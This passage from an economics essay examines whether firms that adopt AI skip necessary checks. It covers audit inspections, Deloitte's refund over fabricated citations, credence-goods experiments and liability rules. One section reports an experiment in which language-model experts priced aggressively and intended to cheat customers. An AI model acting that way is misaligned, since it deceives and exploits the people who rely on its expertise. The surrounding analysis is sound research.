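People still have to make the difficult judgements. In the FRC's latest inspections, the most troublesome area was impairment, or writing down an asset that is worth less than the books show. Inspectors found faults in 49% of the audits where they looked at it, most often in how auditors had challenged management's assumptions. AI can compare a forecast of 6% annual growth with ten years of missed forecasts. An auditor then has to decide whether management's explanation is believable, and perhaps tell the finance director that it isn't.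 The FRC's announcement of the guidance, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), stresses that the human auditor remains accountable.

Under the guidance, the amount of human review can vary by tool. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be appropriate. A firm may accept a higher risk of AI errors if the audit as a whole becomes less risky.

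### The fee cut at KPMG

Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, the UK-based body that coordinates KPMG's national firms. In 2025 KPMG International told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, which cites people familiar with the talks. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025. KPMG International would have paid in pounds, so the exact size of the cut depends on exchange rates.

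Besides citing AI, KPMG International argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years. Nobody outside the talks can say how much each argument contributed to the $59,000 reduction. The case shows that a client can use AI and a threat to leave as bargaining tools, but not that Grant Thornton now checks less.

Whether a lower fee leads to less checking depends on how much AI saved. Suppose the audit had cost Grant Thornton $340,000. If AI cut that by 20%, or $68,000, the firm could accept the lower fee, keep every check and still earn $9,000 more. If AI saved only 5%, or $17,000, the firm would have to give up $42,000 of profit or cut something else, most obviously review hours.

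KPMG International is also an unusual client. It has no public shareholders, and the finance chief who led the talks was a long-time audit partner who knew how auditors spend their time. Most companies can't argue about audit methods as confidently, though some may now try.

Wider data show no general fall in fees. Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks company disclosures, reported in November 2025 that average audit fees had risen in the previous year in every European country it surveyed except one. Higher wages and more complex audits can also raise fees, so the increase doesn't prove that auditors have enough time. It would be more useful to know how many hours senior staff spend on each audit before and after their firm adopts AI. The FRC's 2026 data on audit firms show continuing workload pressure and high turnover among experienced staff, but neither finding is specific to AI.

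### Low-balling and cheap audits

Auditors were cutting prices to win clients long before AI. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation*, explains why an audit firm may take on a new client at a loss. A new auditor has to learn the company's business, and changing auditors also takes up the company's time. An auditor already in place can therefore charge slightly more than the work costs without losing the client. Audit firms compete for that future profit by offering a low fee in the first year, a practice called low-balling.

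Suppose an audit costs $400,000 a year, plus $100,000 in the first year to learn the client's business, and switching auditors costs the client $50,000. At a 10% interest rate, DeAngelo's reasoning gives a first-year fee of about $364,000, $136,000 below cost. The auditor then charges about $414,000 in each later year and slowly recovers the loss.

The first-year loss doesn't weaken checking, because the auditor bears it whether or not they are careful. Their incentives depend on future profits, which are worth $150,000 at the start of any later year and would be lost with the client. If the client would leave over a missed error, the auditor has a reason to check carefully, but if managers would dismiss an auditor who found an error, the auditor has a reason to overlook it. On this view, a ban on low first-year fees wouldn't make auditors more independent.

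AI could make it easier to switch auditors. If a new auditor's software can learn the business for $20,000 instead of $100,000, the existing auditor has only $70,000 at stake. Threats like KPMG International's then become more believable. The smaller stake would weaken checking where clients punish missed errors, but an honest auditor would also lose less by standing up to a client who wants errors left alone.

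Some evidence that cheap audits are worse comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014), in *Fee Pressure and Audit Quality*, estimated a normal fee for each US company and compared it with what the company paid. In 2008, companies that paid less than normal were more likely to have misstated their accounts. Auditors may have done less work because their fees were lower. But companies in trouble may also have been more likely both to demand discounts and to misreport, so the correlation doesn't show what caused the misstatements.

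Earlier AI tools seem to have lowered costs without making audits worse. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, used more than 310,000 CVs from 36 large audit firms to measure how many AI specialists each employed. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment was associated with a 5.0% lower chance that a client had to restate its accounts, and with 0.9% lower fees. Accounting staff numbers were 7.1% lower after four years. The study predates current language models, and firms that invest in AI may be better run in other ways. Still, restatements were lower even though staff numbers also fell, which suggests that fewer people need not mean worse audits.

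### What inspectors found

PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits in 2025. The deficiency rate is the share in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. Jha gives the rates for each group of firms:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
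| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The improvement began before 2025. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the rate for all firms at 46% in 2023. Rates also vary widely among the six largest US firms. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) lists 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, but 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. In a separate programme for the auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they chose in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

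UK results changed less. In the year to mid-2026, the FRC inspected 116 audits and rated 79% as good or needing only limited improvement, the same as the year before. The number needing significant improvement fell from ten to three, though chance could explain part of this small change. At the six largest firms, the share with those good or limited-improvement ratings fell from 86% to 83%, but it had been 74% four years earlier. At the other firms, it rose from 38% to 46%, which was six of only 13 audits inspected.

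The FRC (2026) said that audit quality "continues to improve" but remains inconsistent. For the second year running, only half of BDO's inspected audits had good results. Each of the Big Four reached at least 89%.

### Better audits or gentler inspectors?

The size of the US improvement has made some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that the Big Four's rate fell faster as it approached zero, when further progress should have become harder. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and then to 5%. The post estimates the odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000.

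Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The Big Four's reports all had the same date the year before, but are now dated up to nine weeks apart. The post suggests that the board may have removed some findings after firms objected, though it labels this as speculation. Enforcement has also weakened, with 37 completed actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

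The rate fell by 60% at the largest firms and by 65% at other US firms with more than 100 clients. If the board had protected only the largest firms, their rate should have fallen by more than the others'. The rate at the non-US members of the global networks rose slightly, whereas general leniency should have lowered it too. In the UK, a different regulator also found most Big Four audits sound, which is a partial check on the US results. The American improvement is therefore probably real in part, though 8% may well be too low.

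The PCAOB hasn't explained it either. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the board was still working to identify the causes. The board suggested that the smaller improvement in 2024 came from more face-to-face work, better training, more resources and closer supervision, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). That list doesn't include AI, and closer supervision means more checking.

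### What inspections would miss

Inspectors review old audits. BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026) notes that the FRC's latest results for the firm cover accounts with year-ends from June 2024 to March 2025. The results came out 16 to 25 months after those dates. If auditors skimp on audits of accounts with a December 2026 year-end, the FRC will probably not report it until July 2028. Its inspectors also saw only limited use of generative AI in the past year, so the results provide little evidence about the tools that firms are adopting now.

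Inspectors who judge an audit by its file can also miss poor work. If generative AI writes the documentation, the file could look thorough even though nobody thought hard about its conclusions, just as an AI-written compliance note can describe a check that a broker never made. An inspector would have to repeat some of the work, or question the people who did it, to find out.

This year the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms to its inspections and found no significant difference in quality. This reduces the common concern that inspection results may not represent other audits because regulators tend to choose risky ones.

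A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, states that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. The 312 appear to be those of the six largest firms. If so, their deficiency rate of 13% implies about 40 deficient audits for the one restatement. This is only partly reassuring, because a company restates its accounts only after someone finds the error. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before the company collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing.

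### What firms don't measure

A firm could compare similar audits done with and without an AI tool, and so learn sooner than its regulator whether the tool was helping. But the FRC's 2025 review found that none of the six largest firms formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, and often did so to manage software licences.

KPMG UK's head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, replied in Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) that the effect on quality was "a subjective matter". She said the firm tracked adoption and was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI for every engagement. A firm can plant false invoices in a test ledger and count how many its staff find, even though no single number can measure good judgement. Counting AI users can't replace such a test. The FRC's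 evidence dates from 2024, so firms may have improved since. The FRC now plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI.

Offshoring makes AI's effect harder to isolate. UK firms have long sent routine testing to cheaper centres, particularly in India. The FRC now finds that remote teams increasingly make professional judgements, some on complex matters. Umesh (2026) reports in *Big Four’s offshore audit model draws scrutiny from UK regulator* that about a quarter of KPMG UK's audit staff work offshore. Umesh also reports that two auditors at Big Four firms told the *Financial Times* they worried about the quality of some offshore work.

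Staff abroad can be just as skilled, and the FRC reports that including them fully in quality management helped some firms keep quality consistent across locations. But someone questioning an estimate from abroad may know less about the client and have less standing to challenge its managers. If audits get worse after a firm adopts AI, an investigator will need to know whether the firm also moved judgement work abroad that year.

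### Selling what the software finds

A tool that reads every transaction may find things that managers would pay to know, such as duplicate payments or customers who always pay late. In November 2026 the FRC published guidance on when auditors can tell managers what a tool has found or let them use it themselves (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). The FRC sees more danger to the auditor's independence when the work behind a finding was not part of the audit. It also warned firms not to overhype AI to sell extra services, according to Hodge (2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

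AI could weaken an audit, even without making errors, by giving the auditor more profit to lose. In the low-balling example, the auditor had $150,000 of profit at stake. Suppose it also sold the client $200,000 of data analysis each year at a 20% margin, which is within the UK's cap on non-audit fees (70% of the audit fee). At the same interest rate, the total at stake would rise to about $590,000, giving the auditor much more reason to avoid an argument with management.

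### Why checking seems to have held up

There is no good evidence so far that competition has weakened checking in company audits. The American results improved, the British results held steady, and Ideagen's November 2025 survey found that average fees had risen in nearly every European country it covered. One fee cut doesn't outweigh these findings, and Deloitte's refund over AI errors in Australia was for a consulting report, not an audit. But most of this evidence comes from audits that made little use of generative AI, so it can't rule out a decline that began in 2026.

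Firms can get better results and still not check enough. In the invoice example, an auditor who read only 30 flagged invoices would have about a 36% chance of seeing a fake. That is 12 times the chance with the old random sample, but the firm would still be checking too little if reading another 30 cost less than the harm it prevented.

Repeated inspection is probably the main protection against skipped checks, because auditors can face consequences for skipping one even when the accounts are right. Winning the contract before the work starts also helps, since auditors can't then lose the job to a faster rival by taking time to check. The largest firms have valuable reputations and can spread the cost of training and review systems over many clients.

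Smaller firms generally have more rivals and less money for such systems, and their results are worse. In the US, firms with 100 or fewer listed clients had a deficiency rate four times that of the Big Four. This fits the theory that thin margins weaken checking, but these firms also have different clients and are inspected less often. At UK firms outside the largest six, professional bodies gave good marks to 92% of the audits of smaller organisations they inspected, while the FRC gave good marks to 46% of the audits it inspected. Some of the gap must be because the FRC inspects harder audits or is stricter.

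The protection would weaken if fee cuts spread while inspections became less strict. Regulators could spot this early by recording three more facts for each audit they inspect: how the fee changed, how many hours senior staff worked, and how many of the items flagged by AI were followed up.

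## When customers and reputation restore checking

Audit regulators look for skipped checks, but most intermediaries have no inspector. The main threat they face may be that customers learn of an error and take their business elsewhere. A firm can lose other current and potential clients as well as the one affected by the error.

### What reputation needs

Reputation can make a firm check only if its errors surface soon, people trace them to the firm, later buyers remember them, and those buyers have a better alternative. If any one of these conditions is weak, reputation may not be enough. In the citation example, a check that cost $30 was worth only $14.25 to the law firm. Suppose the firm also expects $100,000 of future profit from its other clients. If a fifth of them would hear about a traced error and half of those would leave, the firm has another $10,000 at stake. The check is then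 worth $42.75, so the firm makes it. If only one client in 20 would hear about the error, the check is worth about $21 and the firm skips it.

| Condition | Mortgage brokers | Lawyers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors surface soon | Weak: often only if the borrower stops paying | Strong for fabricated citations, weaker for misdescribed cases | Weak: often years later |
| People trace errors to the firm | Weak: the borrower, an accountant or the lender may be to blame | Strong: a lawyer signs the filing | Strong: the firm signs the opinion |
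| Later buyers remember | Weak: loan files are private | Moderate: court orders are public, but clients have to look | Moderate: regulators publish results for the larger firms |
| Buyers have somewhere better to go | Moderate: many rivals, but careful ones are hard to identify | Moderate, for the same reason | Weak for large companies, which have few firms to choose from |

Customers and reputation are most likely to restore checking among lawyers, at least for fabricated citations. They are least likely to do so among brokers. Borrowers who remember brokers' records might even make things worse, since a broker known for getting doubtful incomes approved will attract borrowers who need that. Lenders are better placed to track a broker's record, because each lender sees many files from the same broker and loses money on the bad ones.

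### An experiment with hidden quality

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these forces on 936 students. In each group, four students played sellers and four played customers for 16 rounds. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. The expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while the cheap one cost 2 points and solved only the small problem. Customers paid a price for the treatment and received 10 points only if it worked.

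Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and customers decided whether to buy. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. The seller then learned which problem the customer had, chose a treatment and charged one of the posted prices. Customers saw only their own payoff, so a seller could give the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem, give the expensive one to someone who didn't need it, or charge for the expensive one after providing the cheap one. Giving the cheap treatment for a big problem most closely resembles skipping a necessary check.

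Dulleck and colleagues switched four conditions on and off, which made 16 versions of the game:

- Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that worked.
- Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the treatment actually provided.
- With reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had used before, but they didn't learn how other customers had fared.
- With competition, customers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose among them.

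The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved.

| Rule for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability mattered far more than anything else. With no rule for sellers, competition cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 points and raised the share of customers who bought from 45% to 73%. But sellers gave the cheap treatment to 73% of customers with big problems, compared with 53% without competition. The experiment shows that lower prices and more trade can coexist with very poor service. It doesn't show that competition made cheating worse, because that difference was not statistically significant.

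Reputation was also disappointing. With no rule and no competition, it increased the share of customers buying treatment to 63%, from 45%, but sellers treated them no better. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may have become too trusting. They also point to earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation worked much better but buyers always detected poor quality. In their own experiment, a seller who gave everyone the cheap treatment still satisfied the half of customers with small problems. An intermediary that skips checks can likewise satisfy most customers when most of its AI's output is correct.

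Even with no rule, reputation or competition, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, but customers had no reliable way to find them.

The liability result needs cautious interpretation because the software prevented sellers from breaking the rule, whereas a real firm pays only for errors that somebody traces to it. Without competition, liability raised the average price paid from 7.1 points to 7.8, although customers were still better off overall. With competition, sellers under liability earned less than the 1.6 points they would have received for staying out of the market. A real market might therefore lose some careful firms if price competition is strong enough.

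### When the expert is an AI

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* used the same payoffs with language models in some of the roles. Four experts competed for four customers in single rounds, so no expert could build a reputation. When models played both sides without a liability rule, no transaction succeeded. The AI experts priced aggressively and intended to cheat, and the AI customers didn't trust them. Human customers were generally less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one unless a liability rule protected them.

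The results improved when human experts could delegate to a model and choose its goal. Many told it to seek the best total outcome for both sides rather than the expert's own profit. When customers could see that choice, they favoured those experts, and the market did better than an all-human market, even without a liability rule. The gain disappeared when the choice was hidden.

In principle, this gives clients something to judge before they buy. A law firm could publish the instructions it gives its AI reviewer, including how heavily the reviewer should weigh a missed error. However, the experiment guaranteed that the model followed the published goal. A real firm could publish one set of instructions and use another, and even a sincere instruction to be careful doesn't show how many errors the reviewer catches.

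### Financial advisers who keep working

Unlike customers in these experiments, clients of US financial advisers can look up a seller's history, because advisers must disclose complaints and disciplinary events in a public database. Egan, Matvos and Seru used these disclosures in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to see what happened to advisers after misconduct.

About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. After misconduct, about half of advisers kept their jobs. Of those who lost them, 44% found work in the industry again within a year, at less reputable firms and with a 10% cut in pay.

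Employers therefore punished misconduct, but other employers undid part of the punishment. The study doesn't follow each adviser's later clients, but it finds that misconduct was most common at firms that serve individual investors, and in counties where people were older, richer and less educated. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and serve unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean record to attract sophisticated ones.

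The public database helps only the people who use it, and according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, unsophisticated investors don't know it exists. Public sanction orders may not make clients avoid careless lawyers for the same reason. A company with its own legal department will probably look up a lawyer's record, but someone hiring a lawyer for the first time may not know where to look.

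The comparison has limits, since the misconduct included unauthorised trading and fraud, which are worse than failing to check a reference. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* puts the median settlement paid to customers at $40,000. If buyers forget conduct that serious, they will probably forget a bad citation sooner.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. The report, dated July 2025, cited publications that did not exist. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, write that it also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

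Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance that September. Near the end of the project, its staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against the sources. Reviewers corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologized to the employment department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed."

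Two of the conditions for reputation were met. The errors surfaced about seven weeks after the date on the report, when an academic contacted a journalist, and the report was clearly Deloitte's. But an outsider found the errors. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) says that the Finance Department learned of them from the media. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the contract.

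Even that refund should have justified checking the references. Suppose checking 150 references took A$45 of staff time each, or A$6,750 in total. If an unchecked list was almost certain to contain a fake, checking was worthwhile as long as the chance of being caught exceeded about 7%. Weak penalties are a poor explanation for this failure, as they are for lawyers who cite invented cases, and a breakdown in the firm's own review fits better.

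Future work from the department was worth far more to Deloitte than the refund. Tadros and Karp report that the department had given Deloitte almost A$25 million of contracts since 2021 and would not say whether it would hire the firm again. At a 20% margin, which is only a guess, those contracts brought in about A$1 million of profit a year.

It is unclear whether Deloitte lost any of this work. In December 2025 officials were reviewing its place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Two months later, the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) described problems with four other suppliers but not with Deloitte, which officials may have covered in a separate brief. A fall in Deloitte's government revenue would be hard to attribute to the AI errors, because government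 contracts with the Big Four began declining before those errors. The contracts had fallen 51% since 2021–22, according to the Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026).

The government's own records may also omit the episode. A twice-yearly report to the Senate lists breaches of the supplier code of conduct, but only for consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million. Officials have proposed a register of suppliers that seriously underperform, but the draft covers digital contracts that are strategically significant or worth more than A$4 million. A report that cost A$440,000 falls below both thresholds.

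### Later errors, and what buyers do punish

Similar errors came to light in Canada in November 2025, when *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a healthcare report that attributed fake studies to real researchers. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid C$1.6 million for it. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that Deloitte helped the government write its response to the story. A government that has relied on a bad report shares the embarrassment, so it has a reason to play down the errors instead of warning other buyers.

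Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that the study contained fake references and gave the sum of two costs as A$399 million when they added up to A$659 million. The state asked for a refund in October 2026, although it had been told that the errors did not change the findings. The study's title dates it to 2025, so Deloitte may have written it before the federal refund, which makes it weak evidence that the earlier scandal failed to change the firm's habits.

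In June 2026, KPMG withdrew its own report on AI agents, eight months after releasing it. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, credits GPTZero with discovering the hallucinations. Like the academic who read the welfare report, GPTZero was not the customer, but it sells AI detection software and so gains publicity from such cases.

Australian governments have punished other failures much harder. PwC Australia agreed not to bid for new federal work from April 2024 to July 2025 after breaches of confidentiality, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in procurement* (2025). Michael West Media's *‘Dubious honour’* (2026) reports allegations that KPMG Australia used one client's confidential documents to pitch for audits of others. Cueto's *KPMG Australia cuts 387 jobs as scandal collapses consulting revenue* (2026) says the firm was shut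 out of federal contracts and its consulting revenue had fallen by nearly a third. The fall took place over three years, so the scandal can't explain all of it.

In the most encouraging case, a smaller one, the Department of Finance suspended McNair yellowSquares, a research company, from a supplier panel in August 2024. An independent report attributed the incidents behind the suspension to one employee who broke company policy. When McNair returned a year later, it had strengthened its data validation, put GPS tracking on its devices and introduced spot checks by supervisors. A credible threat of losing business can therefore restore checking. Buyers seem willing to make that threat over dishonesty, but they have mostly treated AI errors as defects for the seller to fix.

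### A discount or proof of checking

Buyers who know that a firm uses AI can ask for a share of the savings, evidence that someone checked the output, or both. KPMG International asked its auditor for a lower fee. McNair's government customer wanted better controls, and Western Australia wanted its money back. These buyers are too few to show which demand is more common among companies.

The Australian employment department asked about AI before the work began. Deloitte set out the risks and safeguards of a tool for analysing computer code, and the department approved it after an internal assessment. But the false citations came from AI that staff used later, for what looked like routine formatting. A buyer who approves only the main use of AI can easily miss a smaller use that introduces errors.

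Surveys of buyers need careful reading because the organisations that run them often have something to sell. A company that sells checking software benefits if buyers say they want proof, and a firm with high fees benefits if they say they care more about quality than price. Nearly all buyers will agree that checking matters if they give up nothing by agreeing. It would be more revealing to ask them to choose between, say, a 10% discount and an independent re-check of 50 items at the full fee.

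### Warranties, certificates, logs and paid checkers

A firm can offer a warranty, which promises a payment or free correction if the work is wrong, or an indemnity, which covers the client's resulting losses. Suppose the law firm in the citation example promises $6,000 for each bad citation the client finds. Together with the existing $5,000 penalty, this makes a check that costs $30 worth $31.35 to the firm, so the firm checks. Keeping the promise costs about $18 per citation if the firm checks nothing, but only 90 cents if it checks everything.

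The warranty fails if nobody looks for errors. If clients find only 10% of errors instead of 30%, the check is worth about $10 and the firm goes back to skipping it. An indemnified client may also look less carefully, since someone else will pay for the damage. The warranty doesn't protect a lender or investor who relies on the work unless the contract covers them too. Liability limits can also reduce what buyers recover. Deloitte's letter, for example, carries a standard notice that a scheme under professional standards law limits its liability.

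Certification could help clients who can't judge the work themselves, but how much it helps depends on what the certifier tests. A certificate showing that staff had completed AI training would not have prevented the errors in the Deloitte report, since the whole team had been trained. To catch such errors, a certifier would have to re-check finished work against the original sources. If the firm chooses and pays the certifier, it can shop for a lenient one, as bond issuers can with rating agencies.

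Logs of who checked what make it harder to bill for a review that never happened. Verifiability played roughly the same role in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. It achieved nothing on its own, but together with competition and reputation it raised the market's share of the possible gain to 46%, about half of what liability achieved. A log may therefore help clients who can compare firms and remember how each performed. But a record that a reviewer had a case open for four minutes doesn't prove that they understood it, and software can generate a convincing log of checks that nobody made.

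An independent checker avoids some of these problems if it has no reason to please the seller. A checker paid by the seller has such a reason, because it may not be hired again if it finds too many errors. The buyer can reduce this problem by choosing the checker, even if the seller pays, and by requiring that the fee be the same whatever the checker finds.

### How to buy checking

A buyer who wants checking can pay for it directly and test whether it happened. Consider a company that orders a report with 200 references. It could proceed as follows:

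1. Define an error in the contract. For example, every reference must exist and must support the sentence that cites it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.
2. Require the firm to supply a link or page number for each reference, so that a re-check is cheap.
3. Choose the references to re-check at random, after delivery, so that the firm can't prepare only those.
4. Have someone with no stake in the result compare them with the original sources.
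5. Hold back part of the fee until the re-check is finished, and keep a fixed amount for each error found.

The amount has to be large enough that skipping the checks doesn't pay. If the buyer re-checks a share s of the references, the smallest deduction that works is

deduction per error = c ÷ (e × d × s).

Suppose a check costs $30, 5% of the AI's references are wrong, and the firm's checks catch 95% of those errors. If the buyer re-checks 20 of 200 references, it must deduct at least $6,316 for each error it finds to make checking worthwhile for the firm. Holding back $14,000 and keeping $7,000 for each error, up to two, is just enough. A firm that checks every reference spends $6,000 and can expect to lose about $350 in deductions for errors it misses, compared with about $6,460 in deductions if it checks nothing.

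The buyer must cover the firm's $6,000 of checking in the fee and spend another $600 on the re-check. This prevents about 9.5 errors, so it is worthwhile if each error would do more than about $700 of harm. If a better AI cuts the error rate to 1%, the buyer must either raise the deduction to about $31,600 or re-check half the references. Buying less checking may then make more sense.

A sample of 20 is enough to deter the firm from skipping checks, but the buyer needs a larger sample to judge whether the firm checked this particular report. The table assumes that an unchecked report contains exactly ten errors, and that the buyer accepts a report if the sample contains no more than one.

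| References re-checked, out of 200 | Cost of the re-check | Chance that an unchecked report passes | Chance that a checked report fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $600 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 60 | $1,800 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 80 | $2,400 | 4% | 1.6% |

Re-checking 80 references is therefore reasonable for a first order from an unfamiliar firm. The buyer could drop to 20 once the firm has passed a few times, provided the deductions stay in place.

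A lender could use the same method on brokers' files by confirming a random sample of incomes with employers and deducting from commissions. The method is no use to a borrower who benefits from an inflated income, and it is hard to apply to small jobs. A client who pays $2,000 for a brief can't hold back $14,000, and few lawyers would agree to a deduction several times their fee.

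## Choosing among liability, insurance, inspection and duties to check

Where clients cannot or will not pay for checking, a court, an insurer or a regulator has to change what the firm gains from checking. In the citation example, a check that cost $30 was worth $57 to everyone combined but only $14.25 to the firm. Liability raises L, the firm's loss from a traced error. Inspection raises p, the chance that someone traces the error, and shared tools and records lower c, the cost of the check. A duty that binds every firm removes the advantage a firm gets over its rivals by skipping the check.

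### Setting damages

Making a firm pay for the harm it does is not enough if it often escapes. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily add extra damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula is

damages = H ÷ p.

In the citation example, this gives a penalty of $6,000 ÷ 0.30 = $20,000. An uncaught error then costs the firm $6,000 on average, equal to the harm it does, so the check is worth $57 to the firm as well. If the AI improves until only 0.3% of its citations are wrong, the check is worth $17.10 both to the firm and overall, and the firm rightly stops checking. A penalty of $10,500 would also make the firm check at a 1% error rate, but the firm would stop once the rate fell below 1%, even though checks remain worthwhile down to about 0.53%.

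The firm should lose $20,000 in total, including profit from clients who leave. If a traced error already costs it $5,000, the court should add only $15,000.

The right amount of damages also depends on how hard the error is to find. Suppose opponents spot 60% of invented cases but only 5% of real cases that a brief misdescribes, and each error does $6,000 of harm. Damages should then be $10,000 for an invented case and $120,000 for a misdescribed one. A court that goes by how shocking the error looks would probably award more for the invented case.

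Liability works best where errors surface quickly, someone can trace them to the firm, and the firm can pay. Its great advantage is that nobody has to tell the firm which items to check.

### When the firm cannot pay

The formula can produce damages that a small firm can't pay. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause. In the mortgage example, checking was worthwhile for a broker only if the expected loss from an uncaught forgery was at least about A$9,200. If investigators traced one in 20, that required a penalty of about A$183,000. A brokerage with A$60,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only A$3,000 and it skips the check. Raising the penalty to A$1 million wouldn't change its decision, but it would check if investigators traced more than about 15% of uncaught forgeries.

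A regulator can also threaten to take away the broker's licence, which may be worth more than the brokerage's assets. That threat is less useful if a broker can use someone else to conceal their involvement, as some allegedly did by passing fraudulent loans through referrers.

When a firm has limited assets to pay damages, courts can give it a stronger incentive to check by holding it liable only if it failed to do so. Under a rule that makes the firm pay for every traced error, checking saves it only the liability for the errors it catches, whereas under this rule checking saves it all the liability. If a reviewer catches half the errors, the firm's reward for checking doubles. But the court then has to find out whether anyone really checked, which a log alone can't prove.

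Liability also weakens when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Suppose an error costs 300 small investors $20 each. The total is $6,000, but none will sue over $20. If only one such error in 100 led to a case, damages in that case would have to be $600,000 to match the total harm from all 100 errors. A class action or a regulator can help by combining the claims, though finding the error may still be hard.

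Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare but very large losses. These are the losses small firms are least able to pay, so the rules would need to be backed by insurance or minimum assets. The signs that liability is failing are unpaid judgments, firms that close and reopen under new names, and known errors that nobody sues over.

### Whether insurance rewards checking

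Insurance helps victims get paid, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. In an example from *The judgment proof problem*, someone buys $100,000 of liability cover, although without insurance they would never have had to pay $70,000 of that liability. 70% of the premium therefore protects other people, so such a person may sensibly buy too little cover or none.

A government can make insurance compulsory. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that this tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe their care and less careful if they can't. The requirement may also shut out people with few assets.

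If the law firm facing $20,000 in damages has a policy that pays everything above the first $2,000, the check is worth only $5.70 to the firm, because the insurer gets the other $51.30 of the benefit. An insurer that can see which firms check can return that $51.30 through lower premiums, and the firm will then check, but it won't if every firm is charged the same premium. An insurer that wants careful clients therefore has to inspect some of their work, much as a regulator would.

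In 2025 and 2026 some insurers tried to limit their exposure to AI instead. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. Some malpractice insurers began asking law firms how they use AI.

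The general liability clauses matter much less to intermediaries than an exclusion in professional cover does. General liability policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a client who loses money over a bad brief would usually claim on the lawyer's malpractice policy. Malpractice policies commonly leave out court fines, so a fully insured lawyer may still have to pay those personally.

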